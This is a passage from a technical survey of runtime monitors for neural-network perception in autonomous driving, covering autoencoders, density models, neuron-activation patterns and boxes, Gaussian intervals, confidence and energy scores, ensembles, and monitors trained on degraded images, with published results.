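When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the detected object resembles the training data, and simple rules remove absurd results such as flying pedestrians. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks. The autoencoder is meant to prevent "ghost braking", which is braking for something that is not a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues considered this hazard particularly hard to control,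 since a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system misses but cannot counteract a sudden emergency stop.

The simulator offered eight pedestrian figures and five basic shapes that stood for unfamiliar objects. The team divided them so that no figure or shape appeared in more than one dataset. The development data contained a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes, a woman in business casual clothes and a cylinder. The data for the final, independent verification contained a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid. The autoencoder compressed its input by about 97%, to 1,024 numbers. The team set the threshold at an error of 0.004, where the number of rejected images in the validation data roughly equalled the number of outliers.

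At first, the autoencoder received the whole camera image. This worked for nightfall and heavy fog but not for the basic shapes, because an object takes up so little of the image. In SMIRK's images of 752 by 480 pixels, an object 40 pixels wide and 80 high covers 0.9% of the image. Even if its reconstruction error is ten times the normal level, the average over the whole image rises by only 8%. The team therefore cropped the area around the detected object and stretched it to the proportions of an average pedestrian.

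The verification data comprised 208,884 images. For objects within the stated distances, the results were:

| Share of images | Requirement | Detector alone | Detector with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

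The autoencoder cut the number of false detections from 330 to 23, none of them a basic shape. Without it, the system would have failed its requirement on false detections. In the simulator, SMIRK braked promptly in all 25 test scenarios with a pedestrian and in none of the 13 with a shape. It still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios that began at very short distances.

The autoencoder also rejected 2,762 correct detections, nine for every false detection it removed. Misses within 50 m rose about eighteenfold. Of the correct detections it rejected, 2,546 were of men, and the only man in the verification data is the construction worker. The development data contained nobody in work clothes, so the autoencoder probably treated him as an anomaly for the same reason that it rejected the cubes. All the rejected correct detections were within 50 m, where clothing is easier to see. If a system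 brakes only after accepting a detection, rejecting a correct one may mean that the car does not brake for a person. SMIRK makes this worse because once it rejects an object, it treats that object as anomalous permanently.

The method failed at close range, where reconstruction errors for pedestrians and cylinders overlapped so much that the team switched the check off for objects less than 10 m away. Borg and colleagues attribute the overlap to the small number of close-up images in the training data. The good results at greater distances come from an easy test. The simulated world contains only scripted objects, and the team acknowledges that five plain shapes don't represent the variety of objects on a real road well.

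### Anomalies that an autoencoder reconstructs well

Training an autoencoder improves how well it rebuilds familiar images, but does not penalise it for rebuilding unfamiliar ones just as well. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that an autoencoder can rebuild inputs well even when they are arbitrarily far from the training data.

Their simplest case is a dataset whose points all lie on a diagonal line, for example between (1, 1) and (10, 10). An autoencoder can compress each point to one number by averaging its two coordinates, and rebuild it by writing that average twice. The point (5, 7) becomes (6, 6), which gives a mean squared error of 1, but (1000, 1000) comes back unchanged, with an error of 0. The monitor would therefore reject a point close to the training data and accept one a hundred times further from the origin than the furthest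 training point.

The general proof has the same structure. An autoencoder without non-linear functions, trained to its optimum, projects every input onto a flat surface through the training data. It perfectly reproduces any point on that surface, which extends indefinitely. Adding the ReLU function does not help in the diagonal example, because ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. Bouman and Heskes also found that more complex autoencoders could reconstruct anomalies almost perfectly in experiments on tabular data and real images.

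Other researchers have proposed also checking the compressed numbers, for example by measuring their distance from the training average. This would catch (1000, 1000), whose compressed value is far too large. However, Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that such checks do not always work, because some anomalies are compressed to values close to those of normal data.

### When unfamiliar images look more likely

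Estimating directly how probable an image is might seem safer. Deep density models are neural networks trained to give the training images as high a probability density p(x) as possible, and some can also generate convincing new images. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) observes that this success might suggest that the densities reliably measure similarity to the training data.

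*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) tested three types of density model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher densities to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, than to images like those they were trained on. The same happened with other pairs of datasets, such as when a model was trained on celebrities' faces and tested on house numbers. A monitor that rejected low-density inputs would therefore have accepted the house numbers more readily than the familiar images.

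Part of the explanation is that the house numbers are simpler pictures. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), the models always gave the simplest images the highest densities and tended to give complex ones the lowest. In a model that predicts each pixel from the previous ones and multiplies the probabilities, smooth areas raise the density because their pixels are easy to predict. This is a problem for a monitor on a vehicle, because fog and blur also make images smoother. In the paper, correcting the score for the complexity of the image brought the models level with the best detectors of the time.

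Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) offer a geometrical explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. In a space with many dimensions, the point of highest density can be very unlike a typical sample. For example, a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the origin, where every value is zero. But samples practically never fall near the origin. Their distance from it is almost always close to √3072, or about 55, because 3,072 small deviations add up.

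Nalisnick and colleagues therefore test whether the density of a new input is typical of the densities of the training data, and treat values that are too high as well as too low as suspicious. This is the two-sided cut from the start of the section, applied to one very elaborate property. The test detected the unfamiliar data in several of the difficult pairs, but it can still miss an unfamiliar image whose density happens to be typical.

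### Checks that use pretrained image encoders

These descriptors capture little of what an image shows. Even an autoencoder may miss the overturned truck, because its metal panels can be as easy to reconstruct as those of an upright one. Recent work therefore uses large encoders already trained on broad collections of pictures. The encoder turns each image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that reflects the image's content and style, and developers fit one of the descriptors above to those vectors.

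*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) compared four such encoders. CLIP was trained on pairs of images and captions, while DINO and DINOv2 were trained on unlabelled images. Grounding DINO was built to find objects described in words. Only the descriptor is fitted, on the same images that trained the driving system's own network, and the encoders are left unchanged.

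The simplest descriptor averages the cosine similarity between the new feature vector f and every training vector fᵢ:

c(f) = (1/n) Σ (f · fᵢ) / (‖f‖ ‖fᵢ‖)

This compares directions and ignores lengths. To save time, the monitor can compare f with the mean training vector instead. Both versions rank images in exactly the same order if all the training vectors have been scaled to the same length. Both also describe the data by a single average, and have the same trouble with separate clusters as the Mahalanobis distance.

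A *Gaussian mixture* deals with clusters by fitting several clouds at once:

p(f) = Σ πₖ N(f | μₖ, Σₖ)

Each cloud k has its own centre μₖ, covariance matrix Σₖ and share of the data πₖ. Images on concrete and on grass could each have their own cloud, with low density between them. Keser and colleagues also tried a one-class support vector machine (a close relative of SVDD) and a normalising flow (one of the density models that fail on raw pixels).

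They fitted the descriptors to Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from a car's camera, and tested them on changes in appearance, such as added fog, and on new objects, such as debris on the road. Across twelve datasets, the pretrained encoders combined with density models did better than seven established detection methods. They also used the scores to discard images before another network labelled every pixel by object type. That network did better on the remaining images as the filtering became stricter.

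This last result matters because the monitor uses no information from the network it protects. It suggests that richer features are better indicators of which images are difficult for a network than the simple image properties in Dario and colleagues' runway test were. However, an improvement on the remaining images has to be weighed against the good outputs lost when the monitor rejects the others.

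The method still relies on some assumptions. Fitting the descriptor requires no unfamiliar images, but Keser and colleagues used a few familiar and unfamiliar examples to set the decision threshold. They also chose encoders for which they found no overlap between the training data and the test images, because a score on images that the encoder had already seen would be weak evidence of how well the method handles new ones. A developer who adopts such a monitor also has to run a second large network on the vehicle and explain to a certifier why its features can be trusted.

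## Recording which neurons fire and flagging new patterns

The monitored model already computes features much like those of a pretrained encoder as it produces its output. A monitor can read these activations with little extra computation and compare them with the activations that the training data produced. If an image makes the network respond in a way that no training image did, the monitor rejects the output. It is hard to keep a record of the training activations that is compact but still useful for judging a new image.

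### Patterns of on and off

The coarsest record keeps only whether each neuron fired. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built such a monitor for image classifiers with ReLU neurons. A neuron is on if its output is above zero and off otherwise, so a layer of three neurons with outputs 0, 0 and 2.4 has the pattern 001. The method has five steps:

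1. Choose a layer near the output, where neurons tend to respond to high-level features of the image.
2. Run the trained network on the training images again and note the pattern of every image it classifies correctly.
3. Keep a separate set of patterns for each class.
4. Add to each set all patterns that differ from a stored one in at most γ neurons. The number of differing neurons is the *Hamming distance*.
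5. In operation, look for the new image's pattern in the set of the class that the network predicts, and raise an alarm if it is missing.

For example, a network trained without scooters may classify one as a car. If the scooter's activation pattern is not among the patterns recorded for cars, the monitor warns that the training data do not support the decision.

Suppose the set for some class contains only 001. With γ = 0, the monitor accepts only that pattern. With γ = 1, the algorithm frees one neuron at a time, which gives −01, 0−1 and 00−, where a dash stands for either 0 or 1. Together these patterns cover 001, 101, 011 and 000. With γ = 2, the monitor accepts everything except 110, and with γ = 3 it never raises an alarm.

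In real layers, a much larger share of the possible patterns stays uncovered. Forty neurons have about 1.1 trillion possible patterns, and each stored pattern has 40 neighbours at distance 1 and 780 at distance 2. Even if 60,000 training images all had different patterns with no shared neighbours, γ = 2 would cover fewer than 50 million patterns.

That is still too many to search one by one, so Cheng and colleagues store each set as a *binary decision diagram* (BDD), a graph of yes-or-no questions about the neurons. Paths that continue in the same way share the rest of the graph, and the diagram skips any neuron whose value makes no difference. To look up 100 in the enlarged set above, the monitor first finds that neuron 1 is on, which leaves only 101 as a possible match. Neuron 2 matches, but neuron 3 is off where 101 has it on, so the monitor raises an alarm. A lookup needs at most one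 question per neuron, however many patterns the set contains.

### Choosing the neurons

Diagrams can become very large as the number of neurons grows, and Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 variables. For larger layers, they monitor only the neurons that matter most for a class. They calculate |∂n_c/∂nᵢ|, which measures how much the score n_c of class c changes with a small change in neuron nᵢ, and keep the neurons for which this quantity is large. If the monitored layer is the last one before the output and nothing non-linear follows it, the quantity is the absolute value of the weight connecting the neuron to the class score. The monitor would then keep a neuron with weight −0.9 and drop one with weight 0.02.

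Dropping neurons makes the monitor smaller but also more permissive, because it no longer checks their activity. Developers therefore have to choose the number of neurons and γ together.

### Results on digits and traffic signs

The team tested the monitor on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images, and the monitor watched all 40 neurons of its last hidden layer. The last two columns below follow from the published rates:

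| Allowed distance γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that are errors | Share of all errors caught | Correct outputs flagged, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% | 0.4% |

At γ = 0, for instance, the network errs on 1.19% of all images, and the monitor catches errors on 0.82% of all images (7.66% × 10.70%).

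Cheng and colleagues stress that the monitor with γ = 2 raises no alarm 99.4% of the time and that nearly a third of its alarms coincide with a real error. But it misses about 84% of the errors. The strict setting catches most of them but raises more than eight false alarms for every error caught. They advise using labelled validation images to increase γ until an unseen pattern is likely to coincide with an error. This rule puts credible alarms ahead of catching errors, which may be the wrong priority for a system that can fall back safely.

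In the test on German traffic signs, the monitor covered only the stop sign and only a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. As γ rose from 0 to 3, the share of images flagged fell from 32.92% to 4.58%, and the share of flagged images that the network had misclassified rose from 10.13% to 54.54%. The network's published error rate covers all 43 types of sign, so it can't be used with these figures to calculate the share of errors the monitor caught.

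### Boxes around the activations

An on-off pattern does not show how strongly a neuron fires. The monitor in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead records the lowest and highest activation of each neuron. In the paper's worked example, four training inputs of one class produce the activations (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48) in a layer of two neurons. The monitor stores the intervals from 0.30 to 0.52 and from 0.45 to 0.51, which form a rectangle, or a box when there are more neurons. An input with activations (5, 5) has the same on-off pattern as all four, but is far outside the rectangle.

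One box per class can include a lot of empty space. If sevens with a crossbar produce activations near (1, 5) and sevens without one near (5, 1), a single box around both groups would also contain (5, 5), which neither group produces. Henzinger and colleagues therefore split each class's vectors into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres, and draw a box around each cluster. The monitor accepts an output if the activations fall inside any box of the predicted class.

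A box needs only two numbers per neuron, regardless of the amount of training data, and it works with any activation function. In the comparison by Henzinger and colleagues, which used a laptop with 8 GB of memory, the on-off monitor ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. On MNIST, the box monitor checked 10,000 test images in 2 seconds while watching four layers, and the on-off monitor took 17 seconds while watching one. Building the boxes took 8 seconds and building the on-off monitor took 48, but the 8 seconds apparently leave out the clustering, which the paper lists separately at 159 seconds. Clustering happens once, before deployment, so the time taken to check inputs matters more in a vehicle.

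To test detection, they trained each network on some of a dataset's classes and treated the rest as novel. Monitoring several layers and rejecting an input whenever any layer's activations fell outside its boxes mainly added correct alarms. The benefit was greatest when the network was trained on few classes. When it was trained on many of the ten digits, monitoring the last layer alone was already precise enough.

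"Octagons", more complex shapes that also limit the sums and differences of every pair of neurons, took 121 seconds on one layer. Plain boxes on four layers detected more novel digits with fewer false alarms. Dario and colleagues also chose boxes for their runway detector and applied them to its last layer before the output.

Boxes can also help with formal proof. According to Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, another group arrived at the same monitor independently while trying to verify networks too large for existing tools. The verifier starts at the monitored layer, rather than analysing every possible image, and tries to prove that no activations inside the box can lead to an unsafe output. If the proof succeeds, it holds at runtime as long as the activations stay inside the box, which the monitor checks.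 But the proof covers only the later layers. If the earlier layers turn a picture of a pedestrian into activations typical of an empty road, those activations may also be inside the box.

### Gaussian intervals

A box has to contain every value from training, so one odd image can stretch it. The *Gaussian monitor*, from 2021, assumes that a neuron's activations for a given class follow a normal distribution. It accepts values from μ − kσ to μ + kσ, where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation and k is about 2, so the interval contains roughly 95% of the training values. If every neuron had to be inside its interval, false alarms would add up, as they do with separate cut-offs for image properties. With 64 independent neurons, only about 4% of familiar images would pass. The monitor therefore counts how many neurons are inside and rejects the output if there are too few.

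With one interval per neuron and class, this monitor accepts the same empty combinations as a single box. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, combined the two ideas by clustering the activations of each class and fitting Gaussian intervals within each cluster. They tested the result only on images that the network had misclassified, after setting the threshold so that the monitor accepted 90% of correctly classified familiar images. The table gives the share of errors each monitor caught:

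| Test images | Gaussian monitor of 2021 | With three clusters per class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, familiar | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-10, blurred | 5.0% | 17.0% |
| Traffic signs, familiar | 41.1% | 49.9% |
| Traffic signs, blurred | 28.7% | 38.7% |

Rejecting 10% of images at random would catch about 10% of the errors. On familiar CIFAR-10 images, the older monitor was barely better than that, and the combined one caught about twice as many errors as random rejection would. Both did much better on traffic signs, where they caught 97% of the errors caused by altered contrast.

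The Mahalanobis distance also takes account of neurons that vary together, but without clustering. Applied to the same layer, it did better than the combined monitor on six of the eleven CIFAR-10 test sets, including the familiar images, where it caught 24.2% of the errors.

The choice of value to record mattered more than the clusters. The combined monitor caught 21.7% of the familiar CIFAR-10 errors when it used the neurons' sums before ReLU, but only 1.6% when it used the activations after ReLU. This is probably because ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, which removes the difference between a sum just below zero and one far below it. Using the sums before ReLU from one hidden layer earlier, the monitor caught 11.8%.

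Hashemi and colleagues also tried monitoring fewer neurons. In layers before the last, a neuron's influence on the class score depends on the image, so they ranked neurons by summing the absolute derivatives of the score over many correctly classified images. Monitoring the most influential quarter of the neurons caught 19.6% of the familiar errors, close to the 21.7% caught by monitoring all of them. The loss was larger for unfamiliar objects, where the rate fell from 20% to 12%. Monitoring three quarters of the neurons caught fewer familiar errors than monitoring one quarter, which suggests that these differences are partly due to chance.

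### Monitors that tolerate small changes

On a laboratory race track, tiny changes in the light during the day set off monitors that flag activations outside a stored set. The vehicle was inside its operational design domain (ODD) and nothing unusual was happening, but the activations fell slightly outside the set. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) considers a false-alarm rate of around 1% too high for autonomous driving. His solution is to store, for each training image, all the activations that could result if every pixel changed by up to a chosen amount Δ.

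For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) has an activation of 0.7 for an image with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3. If each input can change by up to 0.1 in either direction, the lowest possible activation is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. A box monitor would extend its interval to include everything from 0.4 to 1.0. An on-off monitor counts the neuron as on if the whole range is above the cut-off and as off if none of it is. If the range crosses the cut-off, the monitor accepts either state.

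Passing such ranges from layer to layer guarantees that the monitor will never reject an input that differs from some training image by at most Δ in every pixel. Developers can instead apply Δ to the values of an intermediate layer. The guarantee rules out certain false alarms but does not prevent misses. The ranges tend to widen with each layer, because the method treats the neurons as if each could reach its extreme independently of the others. If Δ is large or is applied many layers before the monitored one, the monitor may accept activations that no real image would produce.

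On the track, the best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of images, and the robust version reduced this to 0.125%. For a camera that takes ten images a second, that is one false alarm every 80 seconds on average instead of one every 16. Cheng reports that detection of darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed roughly the same. Some other monitors had no false alarms, but they rarely raised any alarm.

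Cheng also proposed using two bits per neuron, so that a pattern records which of four ranges an activation falls into. With suitable cut-offs, such a monitor can reproduce either an on-off monitor or a single box. But the second bit doubles the number of variables in the decision diagram, and the number of bits that differ between two patterns no longer equals the number of neurons that behave differently.

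### From classifiers to object detectors

The monitors so far rely on one predicted class per image, but a street scene can contain dozens of cars and pedestrians. A pedestrian may affect only a few neurons, and which ones may depend on where the person stands. In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (2022), Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues therefore dropped the classes and fitted one Gaussian interval per neuron for all images. They reasoned that street scenes look broadly alike apart from the objects in them.

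They monitored PolyYolo, a detector trained on Cityscapes street scenes. They fitted the intervals to 500 training images and counted how many neurons fell outside them in each of 100 further images. For a new image, the monitor computes the share of those 100 images that had at least as many neurons outside the intervals, and it rejects the new image if this share is below 5%.

In a test on the last hidden layer, the monitor rejected 3 of 100 familiar images. It rejected all 100 images with strong random noise and 91 with moderate noise. It rejected only 7 with the weakest noise, even though the detector was already missing many objects. It did better against weak adversarial changes, rejecting 65 of 100 images.

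The monitor also rejected every one of 200 images from two other driving datasets, KITTI and A2D2. KITTI was also recorded from a car in a German city, so the difference may lie largely in the camera. Hashemi and colleagues counted these rejections as successes without measuring whether the detector had made mistakes on those images. If the detector had found the cars and pedestrians correctly, the monitor would have made a working detector unusable.

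### What an alarm proves

Cheng and colleagues argue that when their on-off monitor reports an unseen pattern, the report is "always genuine", and that this makes the monitor easier to certify than a statistical one. They are right about novelty, because the stored set contains the pattern of every correctly classified training image in the class, and enlarging the set only adds patterns. If a pattern is missing, none of those images produced it, and concluding this requires no assumption about probabilities. Box monitors share this property, but a monitor that uses Gaussian intervals can reject an image from its own training set because the intervals leave out some of the training values.

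An output can be correct even when its activation pattern is new. In the digit test, 89% of the alarms at γ = 0 and 68% at γ = 2 were for correct outputs. The monitor also misses errors whose patterns are familiar. Even at γ = 0, about 31% of the errors had exactly the same pattern as a correctly classified training image of the digit that the network wrongly predicted.

Henzinger and colleagues prove a stronger statement, that a rejected image does not belong to the predicted class. It holds only if the boxes have "converged", meaning that no further image of a known class would enlarge them. The result follows almost directly from this condition, because if the boxes already contain every possible seven, anything outside them is not a seven. Nobody can establish convergence for real-world photographs. To simulate it, they added the known classes' test images to the boxes and then ran the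 monitor on the same images, so the false alarms were bound to disappear.

The guarantee is still useful to a certifier because it is an exact statement about the training data. A developer can look at a rejected image and ask what the training set lacked, and frequent new patterns may show that conditions have changed. Only a test on labelled images can show whether the alarms coincide with errors.

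### Larger networks

The limit on decision diagrams matters less if the monitor does not need them. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a 2023 method that stores every binary pattern in an array and uses a graphics processor to compare a new pattern with all of them in parallel. Storing 50,000 patterns of 1,000 neurons takes only about 6 MB. The method also extends to convolutional layers, which apply small filters at every position in the image. Each filter produces a grid of values called a channel.

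These grids are a problem for a monitor that has a separate limit for each neuron. If a runway appears slightly further left, the same filter fires at different positions, and the monitor may report something new. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) summarises each channel with three numbers: the share of positions where it is active, its lowest value and its highest value. A layer with 64 channels of 56 by 56 positions then needs 192 numbers rather than about 200,000. Because clustering works poorly with very many variables, the method forms clusters from the shares alone, then builds the boxes from all three numbers in several layers.

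It also replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score. For each cluster of the predicted class, the monitor counts how many limits the new image breaks, and the lowest count is the score. An image that breaks 2 of 2,000 limits therefore scores much lower than one that breaks 900, whereas the original box monitor would reject both. Yahiaoui and colleagues report that the score separates familiar from unfamiliar images well on standard benchmarks, but this doesn't show how well it detects wrong predictions.

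*LoRA-BAM* (2025) applies boxes to language models fine-tuned with LoRA, a technique that trains small added layers and leaves the original weights unchanged. The monitor draws boxes around clusters of activations in the added layers and rejects a question if its activations fall outside all of them. Tight boxes would reject paraphrases of familiar questions, so the developers widen each side in proportion to how much the activations vary along it, until 95% of a separate set of familiar questions pass.

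The advice to monitor a layer near the output does not suit every network. *TRIM* (2026) monitors a network that locates objects in three dimensions, using activation statistics from several consecutive frames. It compares two blocks of the network's backbone, which extracts features, with the neck, a later part that combines them. The comparison uses AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen frame that it should flag than to one that it should not. Guessing gives 0.5. The two backbone blocks together did best, and the later block alone reached 0.694. Adding the neck to both blocks gave 0.692 and increased the computation needed to run the monitor. Developers therefore have to compare a new network's layers on labelled data before deciding which to record.

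## Scoring each input from the model's features and outputs

A graded score shows how unusual an input is, while a box monitor only gives a yes-or-no answer. Developers can change the score's threshold without rebuilding the monitor. They can compute the score from the network's activations, its output, or a comparison of several outputs.

### Distance to the training examples

Researchers often call the activations of a late layer the image's *features*. The simplest score is the distance between a new image's features and the average features of its predicted class. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for features that vary together.

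Class averages mislead when a class has several clusters, such as sevens with a crossbar near (1, 5) and sevens without one near (5, 1). If both kinds are equally common, the class average is (3, 3). A strange image with those features would score as a perfect seven, while an ordinary seven at (1, 5) would be 2.8 away.

A *nearest-neighbour* score avoids this problem. The monitor stores the features of every training image and measures the distance from the new image to the k-th closest one. The ordinary seven now scores close to 0 and the strange image 2.8. With k = 1, a single mislabelled training image would give every image near it a low score. With k = 50, an image scores low only if fifty training images are nearby, so genuine cases that are rare in the training data can also score high.

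The better score needs more memory. For ten classes and 512 features, the averages are 5,120 numbers, while the features of 50,000 training images take up about 100 MB. A simple search also compares each new image with all 50,000.

### Learning the threshold from training errors

Most monitors of this kind learn only from examples that the network got right. In 2023, Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, in *SENA*, also used the training images it got wrong. Their method builds a separate monitor for each class. For cats, it works as follows:

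1. Run all training images of cats through the network and record the activations of the second-to-last layer. Keep the cats that the network recognised apart from those it took for something else.
2. Estimate where the recognised cats lie most densely, and keep only the densest 10% as representatives. This saves memory and removes outliers.
3. Measure the distances between the representatives, and from the representatives to the misclassified cats.
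4. Find the range in which these two sets of distances overlap. Set the threshold at the mean of the distances in that range plus one standard deviation.

When the network later predicts "cat", the monitor averages the distances from the new activations to all the representatives. It rejects the output if the average exceeds the threshold.

This design has two weaknesses. Averaging brings back the problem with clusters. If the representatives are split evenly between the two kinds of seven, the ordinary seven and the strange image both have an average distance of 2.8. The threshold also depends on cats that the network misclassified, but the cat monitor has to catch other things that the network misclassified as cats.

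In 38 tests, Ferreira and colleagues compared SENA with the box monitor and with scores based on the network's output. They counted a rejection as correct only if the network was wrong about that input. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient for four of the tests. The coefficient is 1 for a monitor that rejects exactly the inputs the network gets wrong, and about 0 for one that rejects at random.

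| Test | Boxes | Highest softmax | Energy | SENA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, house numbers added | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 network, other scenes added | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 network, blurred images | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| House-number network, altered contrast | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

In the 16 tests with new classes, SENA and the box monitor each came first eight times. In the 16 tests with altered images, the box monitor came first or joint first nine times and SENA four times. Both raised many false alarms on altered images that the network still classified correctly. The output scores raised fewer false alarms but missed many errors. Their thresholds came from the training images, on which a network makes few mistakes, which may have disadvantaged them.

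### Confidence and energy

Researchers call the class scores that go into softmax *logits*. The most common output score is the highest softmax probability, where z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits:

p_max = max e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

The *energy score*, proposed in 2020, uses the same logits without dividing them by their total:

E = −log Σ e^(zⱼ)

Low energy suggests a familiar input, so it is convenient to use −E, which is higher for inputs that look more trustworthy. The two scores can rank the same images in opposite order:

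| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Highest softmax | −E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 73% | 10.3 |
| Image B | 3 | −1 | −2 | 98% | 3.0 |

A monitor that requires 90% confidence rejects A and accepts B. One that requires −E to be at least 5 does the opposite.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 7 from each of A's logits leaves its confidence at 73% but lowers −E to 3.3. Image A gives strong evidence for two classes, and the network may have picked the wrong one. Image B gives little evidence for any class, but even less for dog and horse than for cat. Rejecting A for its low confidence was correct if A is a dog with pointed ears, and rejecting B for its energy score was correct if B is a frog.

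Both scores take almost no computation and work without access to the hidden layers. But standard classifier training depends only on the softmax values, which stay the same when all the logits change by the same amount. It doesn't force the logits of unfamiliar images to be low, so a high −E doesn't guarantee that an image is familiar. Ferreira and colleagues observe in their 2024 survey that output scores have shown promise for detecting unfamiliar and altered inputs but seem to do worse at finding the model's errors.

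### Disagreement between several outputs

When a network's output is a guess, slightly different training might have produced a different one. Developers can therefore look for guesses by training several networks for the same task, called an *ensemble*, running them all on each input and measuring how much their outputs differ.

Averaging their outputs is not enough to measure disagreement. Suppose two networks each give 50% for cat and 50% for dog. Now suppose that one is certain of cat and the other is certain of dog. The average is 50% each time, but the networks disagree only in the latter case. The following measure separates the two, where H is entropy in bits, p̄ is the average output and pₘ is the output of network m out of M:

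disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

Disagreement between networks can be measured as the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. For two networks and two classes, this is 1 − 1 = 0 bits when both networks are undecided and 1 − 0 = 1 bit when each is certain of a different class. Disagreement points to *epistemic* uncertainty, which more training data could reduce. If every network is undecided, the image itself may be ambiguous. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which more data would not reduce. It may make sense for a safety monitor to reject the output in either case.

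An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Its members also need to make different mistakes. If all five were trained on photographs in which every bear stands in snow, they may well all classify a dog in snow as a bear.

*Monte Carlo dropout* gets several outputs from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, so that the network does not rely too much on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, the network gives a slightly different output each time it processes the same image, and the monitor measures the spread of these outputs. This avoids training more networks, but the repeated passes still take a lot of computation. With 20 passes per image, the German drone's person detector would slow from 15 images a second to less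 than one.

A related method makes small changes to the image, such as compressing it, and checks whether the output stays the same. This also requires running the model several times. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that uncertainty estimates with proven accuracy are too slow for real-time use, and that the approximations either still require too much computation or are not reliable enough for safety-critical systems.

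### Boxes of the wrong size and objects that vanish

A monitor can check an object detector's output for physically impossible results, such as a box whose size doesn't fit its position. On a flat road, with the camera level at height h, a person of height H whose feet appear y pixels below the horizon should be about y × H/h pixels tall. If the camera is at 1.4 m, a 1.7 m person whose feet are 100 pixels below the horizon should be about 121 pixels tall. A box 30 pixels tall in that position would mean a person 42 cm tall.

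Developers can write such a rule by hand or learn the usual box sizes for each part of the image from data. Either way, the check takes little computation. It can be wrong when the road isn't flat, and it cannot find a pedestrian the detector missed.

Comparing video frames can reveal some of these misses. If the detector reports a pedestrian in one frame, not in the next, and then again in the one after, it has probably made an error, although the pedestrian might have walked behind a parked van. Even if there was an error, the comparison does not show which frames were wrong, since the detections themselves may be false. Waiting for more frames helps to settle this, but at ten frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 4 m in three frames.

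A detector that misses the same person in every frame is consistent, so the monitor needs another source of information to catch the error. The survey describes systems that compare two cameras to find missed objects, or check the network's output against laser measurements. These comparisons work for the position and shape of objects. A laser can detect an object beside the road, but not whether a speed limit sign reads 50 or 80.

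### Training a monitor on degraded images

The scores so far rely on assumed signs of error, such as distance from the training data or disagreement between networks. Developers can instead train the monitor on examples of conditions in which the model fails. Real failures are hopefully rare, so Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) produced them artificially in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*.

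The team, from the universities of York and Oxford, worked with a network that recognises seven speed-limit signs and is right 98% of the time on clear images. They chose haze and blur as the conditions most relevant to the test. To add haze, they mixed each pixel x with a haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

At ε = 0.4, every difference in brightness or colour between two pixels shrinks to 60% of its original size. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Five levels of haze and five of blur gave 25 combinations, which turned 4,110 sign images into 102,750.

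They then measured the sign network's accuracy for each combination and gave all the images in it the same label:

| Accuracy of the sign network | Combinations | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | 15 | Drive normally |
| 40% to 70% | 7 | Limit the speed |
| Below 40% | 3 | Stop or hand over control |

Finally, they trained a second network to predict the label from the image alone. It was right for 92% of the test images, compared with 60% for always answering "drive normally".

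The 92% probably overstates how well the monitor would do on new signs. The team mixed the degraded images before splitting them into training and test sets, so versions of the same photograph almost certainly ended up in both. Another limitation is that the monitor estimates how bad the conditions are, not whether a particular output is wrong. In conditions that barely qualify for normal driving, the sign network misreads three signs in ten.

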